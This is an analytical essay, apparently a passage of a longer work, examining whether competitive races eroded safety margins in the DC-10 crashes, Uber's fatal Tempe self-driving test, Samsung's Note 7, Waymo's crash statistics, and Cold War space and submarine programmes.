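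Convair's managers did not pass the warning on. *DC-10 Case* attributes this to a "reliance clause" in the contract with McDonnell Douglas, which required Convair to raise any disagreement with the design philosophy during the design stage or pay for changes needed later. By 1972 DC-10s were coming off the production line, and an objection could have left Convair with the bill for refitting them. Design News instead says the managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew. They were probably right, given the test in 1970. But the clause was still bad for safety, because a subcontractor that reported a danger discovered only once the aircraft was in use was liable for the cost of fixing it.

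The FAA had meanwhile begun drafting an airworthiness directive, a public, legally binding order that bars airlines from flying an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, stopped the draft after speaking to the president of the company's Douglas division. They made a "gentleman's agreement" that McDonnell Douglas would fix the door through service bulletins, which recommend changes to airlines but can't require them.

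*DC-10 Case* argues that a public directive would have given Lockheed, which had a similar jet, an advantage over McDonnell Douglas by drawing attention to the DC-10's fault. It also argues that Shaffer was torn because the FAA had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as to keep it safe. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, written soon after the Paris crash, reports that McDonnell Douglas opposed a directive but never officially explained why, and suggests that the company may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shaffer maintained that a bulletin was as effective as a directive, but congressional records showed that several DC-10s were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin.

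The company issued two more bulletins after the one about the wires. In June 1972 it recommended a small window through which ground workers could check a lockpin. The window was one inch across and 15 feet above the ground, and it fogged up quickly. In July the company recommended a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle closed, but it did not mark this bulletin as a safety alert.

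On 6 July 1972 the NTSB recommended that the FAA go further and require a door that could not appear locked unless the lockpins were in place, as well as vents between the cabin and the cargo compartment. McDonnell Douglas offered airlines an improved lock in October 1973, again through a bulletin. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the FAA took its first mandatory action on the door on 6 March 1974, after the second accident.

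### The crash near Paris

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London. Most of its passengers were on that flight because of a strike at British Airways. The man who closed the cargo door noticed nothing wrong. Tests later showed that he could have closed it without much force, because its link was bent and its lockpins were badly adjusted. He could not read the instructions posted beside it, and nobody checked the lockpins through the window. A badly adjusted switch turned off the warning light.

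At about 11,000 feet the two bolts broke and the door came off, as had happened over Windsor nearly 21 months earlier. This time rows of passengers sat above it, and BEA, the French accident investigation agency, attributes the different outcomes to the heavier load on the floor. Six passengers fell out, still in their seats. The floor's collapse severed the cables to the tail, and the plane crashed into a forest 77 seconds after the door opened, according to the FAA. All 346 people on board died.

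McDonnell Douglas recorded that its workers had fitted the support plate to this aircraft, but they had not. The company finished building the aircraft about three months after issuing the bulletins and kept it for another three months before delivery, so it had plenty of time to do the work.

The false record makes it hard to know whether Shaffer's decision led to deaths. The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive would have prevented the crash, because everyone would still have believed the aircraft had been modified. Design News thinks any one of the three main directives issued afterwards would probably have saved the passengers. The answer depends on which change the FAA had ordered, because workers could have skipped a compulsory support plate just as they skipped a recommended one. Floor vents, however, would have helped protect the controls even after the door came off, regardless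 of who had closed it or what was in the records. The NTSB had asked for these vents twenty months before the crash.

### Did the race cause it?

The DC-10 clearly meets one of the tests for a reduced safety margin, because McDonnell Douglas sold it with a dangerous weakness that the company's own pressure test had exposed. Competition with Lockheed is harder to establish as the cause. McDonnell Douglas might have lost its lead if it had redesigned the floor in 1970, but these accounts don't cite any memo in which a manager gave that as the reason for keeping the design. A manufacturer without a rival would also have had reason to save weight.

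There is better evidence that rivalry influenced McDonnell Douglas's behaviour after Windsor. The company opposed a public directive, and bad publicity does much more damage when customers can buy a nearly identical jet from someone else. But it is still an inference that rivalry was the motive. A company with no direct competitor would also have disliked bad publicity about its doors, because airlines could have kept their older jets longer.

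*DC-10 Case* suggests that more attention might have gone to the door, the warning systems and the hydraulics without such intense competition. But it also mentions that Douglas's dominance of the industry from the 1930s to the 1950s may have made the company complacent, a cause unrelated to close rivalry.

The L-1011 is the most useful comparison with the DC-10. Lockheed had the same customers and nearly the same schedule, and its finances were worse, since weak sales could have destroyed the company. Yet it gave the L-1011 four independent hydraulic systems, while the DC-10 had three. One of the four also had a valve ahead of the rear engine that would close if the line behind the valve leaked.

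Lockheed gave its jet a hydraulic shutoff valve from the start, but the DC-10 lacked one, so the pressure of the race did not force a manufacturer to leave it out. The valve's absence mattered in 1989, when the rear engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. Fragments cut the hydraulic lines, and all three systems lost their fluid. The pilots could steer only with the wing engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where more than 100 people died. The FAA then ordered a shutoff valve for the DC-10.

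By the end of the century, the L-1011 had a hull-loss rate of 0.77 per million departures. Cabral and Kretschmer give rates of 2.57 for the DC-10 and 1.90 for early 747s. These figures suggest that the race alone does not explain the DC-10's record. The L-1011 was in the same close race and had a much lower loss rate. Its rate was also lower than that of early 747s, even though the 747 was a year ahead of both and had no close rival of its size.

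These rates are weak evidence, however. Cabral and Kretschmer took them from a newspaper and don't give the number of accidents behind them. If L-1011s had made 5 million departures, a rate of 0.77 would mean four aircraft lost, and two more losses would have raised it to 1.2. Four losses in that many departures would be plausible for an aircraft with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.0.

Hull-loss rates are also a poor measure of the cargo door's danger, because they count losses from every cause, including pilots' mistakes and bad weather. The door destroyed one DC-10, the one that crashed near Paris. If DC-10s had made 8 million departures, a rate of 2.57 per million departures would mean about 21 losses, and leaving out Paris would only lower the rate to about 2.4. A hull-loss rate also counts aircraft instead of people, so a crash that kills 346 people affects it as much as a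 fire that destroys an empty jet.

The comparison between the two companies can't show that the race was harmless, only that a race doesn't inevitably produce a dangerous aircraft. Competition may have reduced safety margins at both companies, but Lockheed may have started with larger ones. Lockheed's engine trouble may also have given its engineers months of extra time to find faults.

McDonnell Douglas's later record gives some reason to look at the company itself. The MD-11, its improved DC-10, had 6.54 losses per million departures, which Cabral and Kretschmer describe as the second worst rate in history. The MD-11 was not part of the original contest with Lockheed. It also sold poorly, so a few accidents would have had a large effect on its rate.

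Lockheed was not more scrupulous in everything, and it got into trouble over accusations that it had bribed officials in Japan, the Netherlands and Italy in connection with sales of the L-1011. Rivalry may therefore have affected the two companies' conduct in different ways. Bribes could win orders without weakening the aircraft, which may help explain how a company could break the rules to sell a jet and still build it well.

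### The crash in Chicago

A shortcut by American Airlines led to the DC-10's worst accident in the United States. On 25 May 1979, one of the airline's DC-10s lost a wing engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed near the airport, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

McDonnell Douglas instructed mechanics to remove the engine first and then the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. American's mechanics instead supported the engine with a forklift and removed the engine and pylon together, which saved more than 200 hours of work per aircraft. They had to position the forklift very precisely, or it could crack the pylon. Cracks from this procedure eventually caused the engine to tear away.

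American Airlines was cutting its maintenance costs, not racing to be first with a new technology. Airlines may cut these costs in any competitive market, and a monopoly may cut them to raise its profits. It would therefore be a mistake to count the Chicago crash as a result of the race between Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas unless something else linked the two.

According to *DC-10 Case*, the pilots could have controlled the plane if they had known that the wing was damaged, but the warning devices they needed were powered by the engine that fell off and had no backup supply. As with the fault in the floor, one failure disabled the equipment meant to help the pilots survive it. More time or money during development might have led engineers to add a second power source, but again it isn't known that competition with Lockheed was the reason they left it out.

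Information about the danger had also failed to reach the people who needed it. McDonnell Douglas knew that American and Continental Airlines were using forklifts, and that Continental had found cracks in two pylons. The rules did not require McDonnell Douglas or Continental to report these cracks to the FAA, and American never learned of them. The FAA could have fixed this without slowing the race by requiring companies to share reports of damage.

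### Penalties from customers, courts and regulators

McDonnell Douglas lost business after each disaster. After the Paris crash, several airlines tried to get rid of their DC-10s and customers cancelled many orders. TWA advertised that it flew only L-1011s and 747s. Davies writes that the DC-10 lost many more orders to Boeing after the Chicago crash, which may also have influenced Pan Am's choice of the L-1011. Each manufacturer therefore had a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes.

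Within weeks of the Paris crash, the families of two passengers had sued McDonnell Douglas for $10 million, and Time expected more suits to follow. The lawsuits made Applegate's memo public.

The threat of losing customers can also make a company hide a defect. An airline could not easily judge the strength of a DC-10's floor, but it could read about a government order to repair the door. By opposing the order in 1972, McDonnell Douglas avoided an immediate loss of sales but raised the risk of a later crash. Competition gave managers a reason to make the aircraft safe, but also a reason to keep quiet if they thought a second accident was unlikely.

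The FAA acted quickly once hundreds of people had died. It ordered changes to the cargo door three days after the Paris crash and soon required the improved lock. After the Chicago crash, it grounded the DC-10 by withdrawing its airworthiness certificate. This affected the manufacturer's customers more immediately than any fine or warning would have, because airlines still have to pay for jets they can't fly.

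Cabral and Kretschmer think the DC-10 panic was "blown out of proportion". They consider a hull-loss rate of 2.57, or one aircraft lost in nearly 400,000 flights, too low to justify either the public's fears or the FAA's decision to ground the aircraft. But that rate covers the decades up to 2000, when most DC-10s had safer doors and floors because of the reaction to the crashes. In March 1974 passengers knew that two doors had blown off in less than three years of service, and that nobody had been forced to repair the others. The FAA could not have known the aircraft's lifetime record when it grounded the DC-10 in 1979.

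The Federal Aviation Administration's most far-reaching order came in 1975. It required manufacturers to make the floors of wide-body airliners strong enough, or vent them well enough, to survive a large hole in the fuselage. The order covered every wide-body then in service (the DC-10, the L-1011, the 747 and the Airbus A300), so no manufacturer could gain an advantage by leaving its floor as it was. Airbus had entered the market with money from European governments, but it needed American approval to sell to American customers.

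The FAA could have imposed the same rule in 1972, at a cost to every manufacturer and without singling out the DC-10. Shaffer therefore had an option besides embarrassing McDonnell Douglas or trusting it. A rule for all wide-bodies would have taken longer to write than an order about one door, but the agency had twenty months.

Even after the Paris crash, the FAA did not review the cargo doors on other types of airliner until 1989, by its own account. In February of that year, long after the 747 had won the first wide-body race, a door came off a United Airlines 747 after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers were thrown out and lost at sea. The NTSB blamed a faulty switch or wiring, a lock that could bend, and the failure of Boeing and the FAA to act promptly after a door opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987.

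## Search engines, smartphones and self-driving cars

The FAA must approve an airliner's design, but no American regulator tests each new search engine or each phone's battery before people can use it. In Arizona, Uber could even put experimental self-driving cars on public roads without applying for permission. Companies in these industries can so release a product early and repair it later. The danger depends mainly on the harm a fault can do before the company repairs it.

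### Search engines

A search engine's safety margin is the work that keeps people's searches private, keeps intruders out and keeps false or harmful results off the page. Bad results are usually easy to fix. Suppose a company tries a new ranking formula on a million searches a day, the formula spoils one in a thousand, and engineers take two days to notice and withdraw it. If each of the 2,000 spoiled searches wastes a minute, people lose about 33 hours in total, and the engineers may have learned something that months of private testing would have missed. A privacy breach is harder to fix, because nobody can take back a leaked search history.

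There seems to be no well-documented case of a search company reducing one of these margins because a rival was close. Being first also mattered less in search than in wide-body jets. AltaVista and Yahoo were popular before Google, but their users could switch in seconds, whereas an airline that had bought DC-10s was tied to them for years.

Google's dominance gives some evidence of what happens to quality when a race ends. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had used its monopoly power to charge more for text ads than a competitive market would allow. The court also found that the ads had become worse for advertisers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, which quotes the ruling. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching,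 in which Google decides which searches are close enough to the words an advertiser has chosen.

This decline cost advertisers money but didn't endanger anyone, so it is only loosely relevant to airliners or AI. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a company will take more care once its rivals are gone. Among makers of generic drugs, though, serious recalls were more common where there was more competition. The two findings are compatible. A drug manufacturer can cut quality because patients don't notice, whereas Google could do so because advertisers who noticed had no comparable search engine to switch to.

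### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung had to recall its Galaxy Note 7 after some of the phones caught fire, because a faulty battery, unlike faulty software, can't be repaired with an update. Samsung is Korean and its main competitor, Apple, is American, so this race was not confined to one country.

Samsung presented the results of its investigation in Seoul on 23 January 2017, alongside three outside firms that had done their own (Samsung 2017). DJ Koh, the head of its mobile business, said that about 700 researchers and engineers had tested more than 200,000 complete phones and more than 30,000 batteries. They concluded that the batteries were to blame. Comms Business also quotes Koh as accepting responsibility, because Samsung had set the target for the battery's specifications and failed to identify the problems that followed.

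The size of the investigation suggests why ordinary testing can miss such a fault. If one phone in 10,000 would overheat during a test, a company that tested 1,000 phones before launch would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, while a company that tested 200,000 would expect about 20. Samsung could have run a much larger test before the launch, but it would have needed more phones, staff and time. Time was probably the scarcest, because a competitor was about to release its own phone.

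The inquiry doesn't settle whether Samsung hurried because of Apple. Exponent (2017), one of the outside firms, worked on Samsung's behalf and describes its task as finding the root cause of the failures in the phone's lithium-ion cells. Engineers can tell from a burnt battery which part failed, but not whether or why a manager shortened the test programme. Koh's admission is equally consistent with Samsung dropping tests to save time and with it carrying out its whole plan but having planned too few tests.

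### The death in Tempe

Investigators examined how Uber made decisions about its self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

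| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second |
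| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the software does not brake hard because it can no longer avoid the collision |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement across the road to predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

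The one-second delay was there because experimental software raises many false alarms, and braking hard for each of them is dangerous too. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable. It is harder to defend the rule that applied after the delay, which kept the car from braking hard when a collision could be made less severe but not avoided. By rough arithmetic, if the car had braked at Uber's limit of 0.71 g from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit Herzberg at less than half the speed.

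### The missing safeguards

Everyone involved expected experimental software to make mistakes, so safety depended on measures to protect people when it did. Uber had removed or neglected several of these measures.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off during tests because their radar might interfere with its own. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

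Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave the driver both jobs. The driver no longer had a colleague who could help spot hazards and whose presence would have made it awkward to watch television.

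A camera filmed the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. Managers therefore knew that operators were looking at their phones, and could have used the recordings to find out how many. Investigators found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved.

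Layers of protection like these are valuable because a hazard has to get past all of them. If three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three, so removing two safeguards lets through a hundred times as many. Uber's remaining safeguard was a person watching a machine that nearly always worked, and people are bad at this. Psychologists call the problem automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine improves, because the person sees fewer failures. The operator had completed the same trip 73 times, and on the night of the crash she spent about a third of it looking down.

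The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. But the board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. It attributed all three to an inadequate "safety culture", meaning the shared values, attitudes and skills that determine how an organisation handles risk. The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It applied its drug-testing policy sporadically.

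In this case, an outsider could have checked the evidence of a poor safety culture before the death, such as whether a safety plan existed and how often supervisors watched the recordings. Without such evidence, safety culture can be a vague explanation, because investigators can always find a poor one after a death.

### Repair after release

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. By September 2018, its engineers had changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions and allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The engineers also removed the one-second delay, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. They changed the radar's frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

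None of these changes seems to have needed a scientific breakthrough, and Uber made them within months. At a search company, finding faults in real use that private testing had missed, and fixing them quickly, would count as a success for early release. Uber fixed its faults only after one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian.

A simple formula shows how far quick repair can help. The expected harm from a hidden defect is

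uses per day × days until repair × chance of harm per use × harm each time.

Repairing faster reduces only the second quantity. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars make 20 trips a day each, and a software defect kills someone once in 100,000 trips. If engineers take 30 days to fix it, the cars will have made 600,000 trips and killed about six people. If they fix it in 5 days, one person will die. If the company learns of a defect only when someone dies, no repair can prevent that death. The spoiled searches in the earlier example wasted 33 hours, even though that defect affected far more people.

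A company can limit the damage while it is still finding defects by starting small. Uber did this when it returned to public roads in December 2018, with two people in each car on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. But rare defects take longer to appear in a small trial. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the route there about 50,000 times, yet no one had fixed the way the software handled a pedestrian in the middle of the road, perhaps because an operator had always been there to take over.

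### Whether rivals made Uber hurry

Uber told the NTSB that it removed the second operator so that it could run more test cars. The same staff could keep up to twice as many cars on the road and collect data faster. This is better evidence of a company giving up a safety margin for speed than anything in the accounts of the DC-10's door, which leave the reader to guess the motive.

This evidence still doesn't establish that competition was the cause. Neither the NTSB's findings nor its statement of probable cause mentions any of Uber's rivals. A developer without competitors would also want twice as much data for the same wages. The evidence would be much stronger if a manager had written that Uber needed the extra cars to catch up with Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent.

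Other developers in the same contest chose differently. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in its test cars. Like Lockheed's extra hydraulic system, the second person suggests that competition left room for a larger safety margin, although this one safeguard doesn't show that Cruise was careful in other ways.

The decision also hurt Uber competitively. It had used single operators for about five months before the crash. Even if this had doubled its testing, Uber would have gained at most five months' worth of extra data. It then spent nine months off public roads and closed its Tempe operation, where it had employed 254 operators. Even a company that cared only about winning should have kept the second operator, if it had judged the risk correctly. Managers who never assessed the risk could not weigh it against the extra data, and a race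 may do the most damage when it combines with a poor safety culture in this way.

### Choosing between lenient and strict states

Uber could test this way because of how American governments divide the regulation of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people drive them. NHTSA had no standards for self-driving systems. It published guidance on twelve areas of safety and invited developers to report how they were handling them, but it neither required nor evaluated the reports. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, though California alone had given testing permits to 62.

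The states filled the gap in different ways. According to the NTSB, three of them had these rules at the end of 2019.

| State | Testing with a person in the car | Testing with nobody in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No application and no special conditions | A written statement that the car meets a few basic requirements, which the state does not verify |
| California | A permit, with trained operators, earlier tests in controlled conditions and reports of crashes | A separate permit, with constant remote monitoring and more extensive earlier tests |
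| Pennsylvania | A voluntary permit, with two operators or extra training at speeds above 25 mph | Not allowed |

Another 21 states had no rules on testing. A developer that disliked California's conditions could test its cars in Arizona instead. Arizona would gain jobs, and a strict state that feared losing them might relax its own rules. States can thus end up in the same position as the four companies that would each test for another six months if the others did too. The federal government could solve this problem with one national rule. The NTSB recommended a step in that direction when it asked NHTSA to make the safety reports compulsory and to assess them.

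It is unclear how strongly states were pulled towards leniency. Developers did not abandon the strict states, as California's 62 permits show. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania applied for its permit voluntarily, and the state required more information from each of them before approving it. Pennsylvania officials said companies value the permit as a stamp of approval. A company worried about its reputation, or about how a jury would judge its conduct, may prefer a state that checks its work.

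A company with a permit in a strict state can still do its riskier tests elsewhere. Uber's self-driving division had offices in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Tempe. Its choice of Tempe for a large testing centre doesn't prove that it was looking for weak rules, since wide roads and dry weather also attract companies that test cars.

It is also unclear whether stricter rules would have saved Herzberg. California required a trained operator who actively monitored the car. Uber trained its operators for three weeks and forbade them to use phones, so it might have met that requirement on paper. Pennsylvania's condition on speeds above 25 mph is more relevant, because Uber was testing at up to 45 mph with one person in the car. But Pennsylvania published that guidance in July 2018, after the Tempe crash, and officials there said the crash had strongly influenced it.

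Rules can also encourage the wrong behaviour. California makes developers report how often a human or the system ends automated driving. Critics have pointed out that a company can improve this figure by letting its software keep driving in doubtful situations. According to the NTSB, nobody had comprehensively studied whether any state's rules reduced harm.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, a much faster response than the FAA's to the door that blew off over Windsor. But the order applied only to Uber. When the NTSB published its report 20 months later, any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. By contrast, the FAA's 1975 rule on aircraft floors covered every manufacturer of wide-body jets.

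### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo at one point moved more slowly than regulators allowed. By early 2019 it was the only company with California's permission to test cars with nobody inside, but it had not started by November. It has since driven far enough without human drivers to publish crash rates, which is rare among the competitors in this history.

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million fully autonomous miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026, the total had more than doubled to about 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided,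 and readers can calculate approximate crash counts from these figures.

| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

The 82% reduction in crashes with any injury is more reliable because it is based on many more crashes. Waymo reported the same figure at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). For serious crashes, the reported reduction rose from 92% to 94% and then to 95%. Because there were only about three such crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, so the rise doesn't show that the cars were getting safer.

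In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, the kind of harm Uber's car did in Tempe, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but outsiders can check parts of them. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, that the reinsurance company Swiss Re collaborated on it, and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash data. It also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the cars would perform on an unmapped country road. They also exclude the years when Waymo tested with human operators, so they are not directly comparable with Uber's record in Tempe.

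Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers confidently. If human drivers on these roads had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have 2.7 on average over the distance Waymo has covered. A company with the same rate would have about a one-in-fifteen chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

Even with these limits, the figures make it unlikely that the race to put driverless cars on the road had made Waymo's cars more dangerous than ordinary ones by 2026. They can't show whether Waymo's cars would have been safer without competitors. Waymo can advertise the figures because passengers can compare injury rates, which they could never do with the floors of two airliners. But a company with worse figures has less reason to publish them, and customers can compare only what companies disclose or a government makes them report.

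## Races between states, set beside the domestic ones

Eight days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests on the state's roads, and he could have suspended every other developer's tests too. In a race between countries, nobody has the power to stop all the competitors. Each government can halt its own project, but it must expect its rival to carry on. Two Cold War races, one to land people on the Moon and one to send nuclear missiles to sea in nuclear-powered submarines, show what governments did in that position.

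### The Apollo 1 fire

In 1961 the United States set a goal of landing people on the Moon before 1970. On 27 January 1967, a few weeks before the programme's first planned crewed flight, three astronauts were rehearsing a launch in their capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc near the floor, and used up the oxygen in less than half a minute. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. All three men suffocated. The first firemen arrived after about nine minutes.

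*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the report on the fire by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, concludes that nobody had recognised the test as hazardous. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules for years without a fire, and its officials believed they had removed everything that could start one. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch sites, the launch centre did not follow its usual procedures for dangerous work because NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. Yet NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen, and other organisations had suffered serious ones. A few days after the astronauts died, a fire in an Air Force oxygen chamber in Texas killed two airmen, so people outside the Moon programme were underestimating the danger too.

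Some of the capsule's weaknesses had little to do with haste. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch and rejected it because it might open by accident in space. The evidence that the schedule affected other choices is stronger. NASA's head, James Webb, told the committee that the redesigned capsule drew partly on knowledge available before the fire, which NASA "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example of the changes, but didn't say whether NASA had known enough to make that one earlier. Managers rarely admit, as Webb did, that a project put off improvements to save time, although he named the schedule as the reason and not the Soviet Union.

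NASA had also known of trouble at North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, sent the company a harsh review of its management. NASA did not tell the committee about this review, which came to light only after the fire. NASA's witnesses said that the faults Phillips found had nothing to do with the accident. Senators Brooke and Percy were less sure. In a statement added to the committee's report, they pointed out that the capsule had been on the production line during the review, and that nobody had identified exactly what started the fire.

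### Stopping in the middle of a race

NASA stopped flying crews and redesigned the capsule. It at first expected a delay of about a year, but the work turned out to be much larger. In January 1968 the committee put the first crewed flight in the second half of that year, about 17 or 18 months late. By then NASA was developing a quick-opening hatch and had strictly limited the flammable material in the cabin. It had also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights.

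The committee found no fault with the delay and wanted safety to come before target dates. Brooke and Percy wrote that landing in the 1970s would not be a "political or technical disaster". NASA accepted the delay without any promise from Moscow to wait. This is strong evidence against the idea that a state in a race has to keep going.

The pause set the programme back less than it might seem, however. NASA kept launching rockets without crews, and successfully tested the giant Saturn V in late 1967. The estimated cost of the whole programme rose by $472 million, about 2%, to $23.19 billion. American astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969, within the original deadline.

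The committee defended that deadline mainly as a management tool, arguing that without a target date the programme would take more and more time and money. A Moon programme without a rival would have needed a date too, so schedule pressure alone doesn't prove that the race caused the fire.

### Soyuz 1

Six weeks after the fire, the Soviet Air Force general Nikolai Kamanin implied in a radio interview that haste had killed the American astronauts and that his own country's programme was free of it. *Challenge to Apollo*, NASA's history of the Soviet space programme, gives a different picture. Soyuz, the new spacecraft on which the Soviet Moon ships were based, had by then failed in all three attempts to test it without a crew:

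1. In November 1966 a Soyuz lost its manoeuvring fuel in orbit and destroyed itself on the way down.
2. In December a rocket failed to lift off. Its escape system then fired by mistake and set off an explosion that killed one man and destroyed the launch pad.
3. In February 1967 a capsule came down on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base. Anyone inside would have died.

Engineers strengthened the heat shield, where the hole had formed. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, then had to choose between another test and a crewed flight. Most of the specialists he consulted recommended flying a crew. Ivan Prudnikov objected that the new shield had not been tested enough, and RussianSpaceWeb describes him as apparently the only dissenter.

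The plan was for two ships to dock and for two cosmonauts to crawl from one to the other through space. The hatch was barely wide enough for a man in a spacesuit, but Mishin opposed widening it because that would have delayed the launch by months. Engineers moved the air supply from the cosmonauts' backs to their waists instead.

Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One of the ship's two solar panels did not open, and the instruments for pointing it failed. Officials cancelled the launch of a second ship and brought Komarov back after about a day. The main parachute stuck in its container, and the reserve could not fill with air. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

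A fourth uncrewed flight might have saved him. The official inquiry found that air pressure inside the container had jammed the parachute against the walls. The Space Review explains that none of the three earlier flights could have revealed this, because one ship blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground, and a hole in the third let the pressure even out. Engineers had also dropped the parachute system from aircraft or other carriers four times without seeing the fault. NASA's history considers an unofficial explanation more likely. Factory technicians had apparently left the covers off the containers while baking a protective coating onto the ships, which roughened the inside walls. If so, another test would have exposed the problem only if the factory had made the same mistake on that capsule. It had made the mistake on both ships prepared for April, so all four cosmonauts would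 probably have died if the mission had gone to plan.

The hurry came partly from politicians. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for almost two years, during which the Americans had flown ten. Its leaders wanted a success, and May Day was approaching. Mishin said in 1990 that his team had never worked without pressure from above, but he denied that it caused mistakes, saying no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. Kamanin, however, wrote in his diary a week before the launch that he was not fully confident, although he saw no strong enough reason to object. Participants have denied receiving an explicit order to fly, but several leading designers may have feared for their jobs, which could have had the same effect.

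After Komarov's death, the Soviet Union also cancelled its crewed flights indefinitely. Within three months, both sides in the Moon race had stopped flying crews, without any agreement between them.

### The submarine K-19

The Soviet Union was well behind in the other contest. The United States was about to send its Polaris missile submarines to sea, and K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles. K-19 was laid down in October 1958 and commissioned in November 1960, according to *The Widowmaker*, a history in the American signals-intelligence service's Cryptologic Almanac.

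On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a pipe failed in the cooling system of one of the submarine K-19's two reactors. The reactor shut itself down, but radioactive material in the fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% or 7% of what the reactor was producing before, and without water the fuel can melt. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) describes how the crew built a new cooling system from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment. Men worked on it beside the reactor in teams of three, for five to ten minutes at a time, protected only by gas masks and raincoats. They prevented a meltdown, but eight of them died within about three months. The Moscow Times' *Navy Veterans Remember K-19 Submarine Accident* reports 12 more deaths over the next two years, and other totals are as high as 30.

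There had been warnings. During an early test of one reactor, the gauges did not work and the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres, twice its design pressure. The captain did not report this, so nobody repaired the strained pipes. In February 1961 one of the reactors lost pressure, and nobody could explain why. Another submarine, K-8, had a leak in its reactor system, and its crew may have had to improvise a supply of cooling water. Russian accounts date that accident to October 1960, a month before K-19 entered service, but Western accounts put it in September 1961, which would be too late for it to have been a warning.

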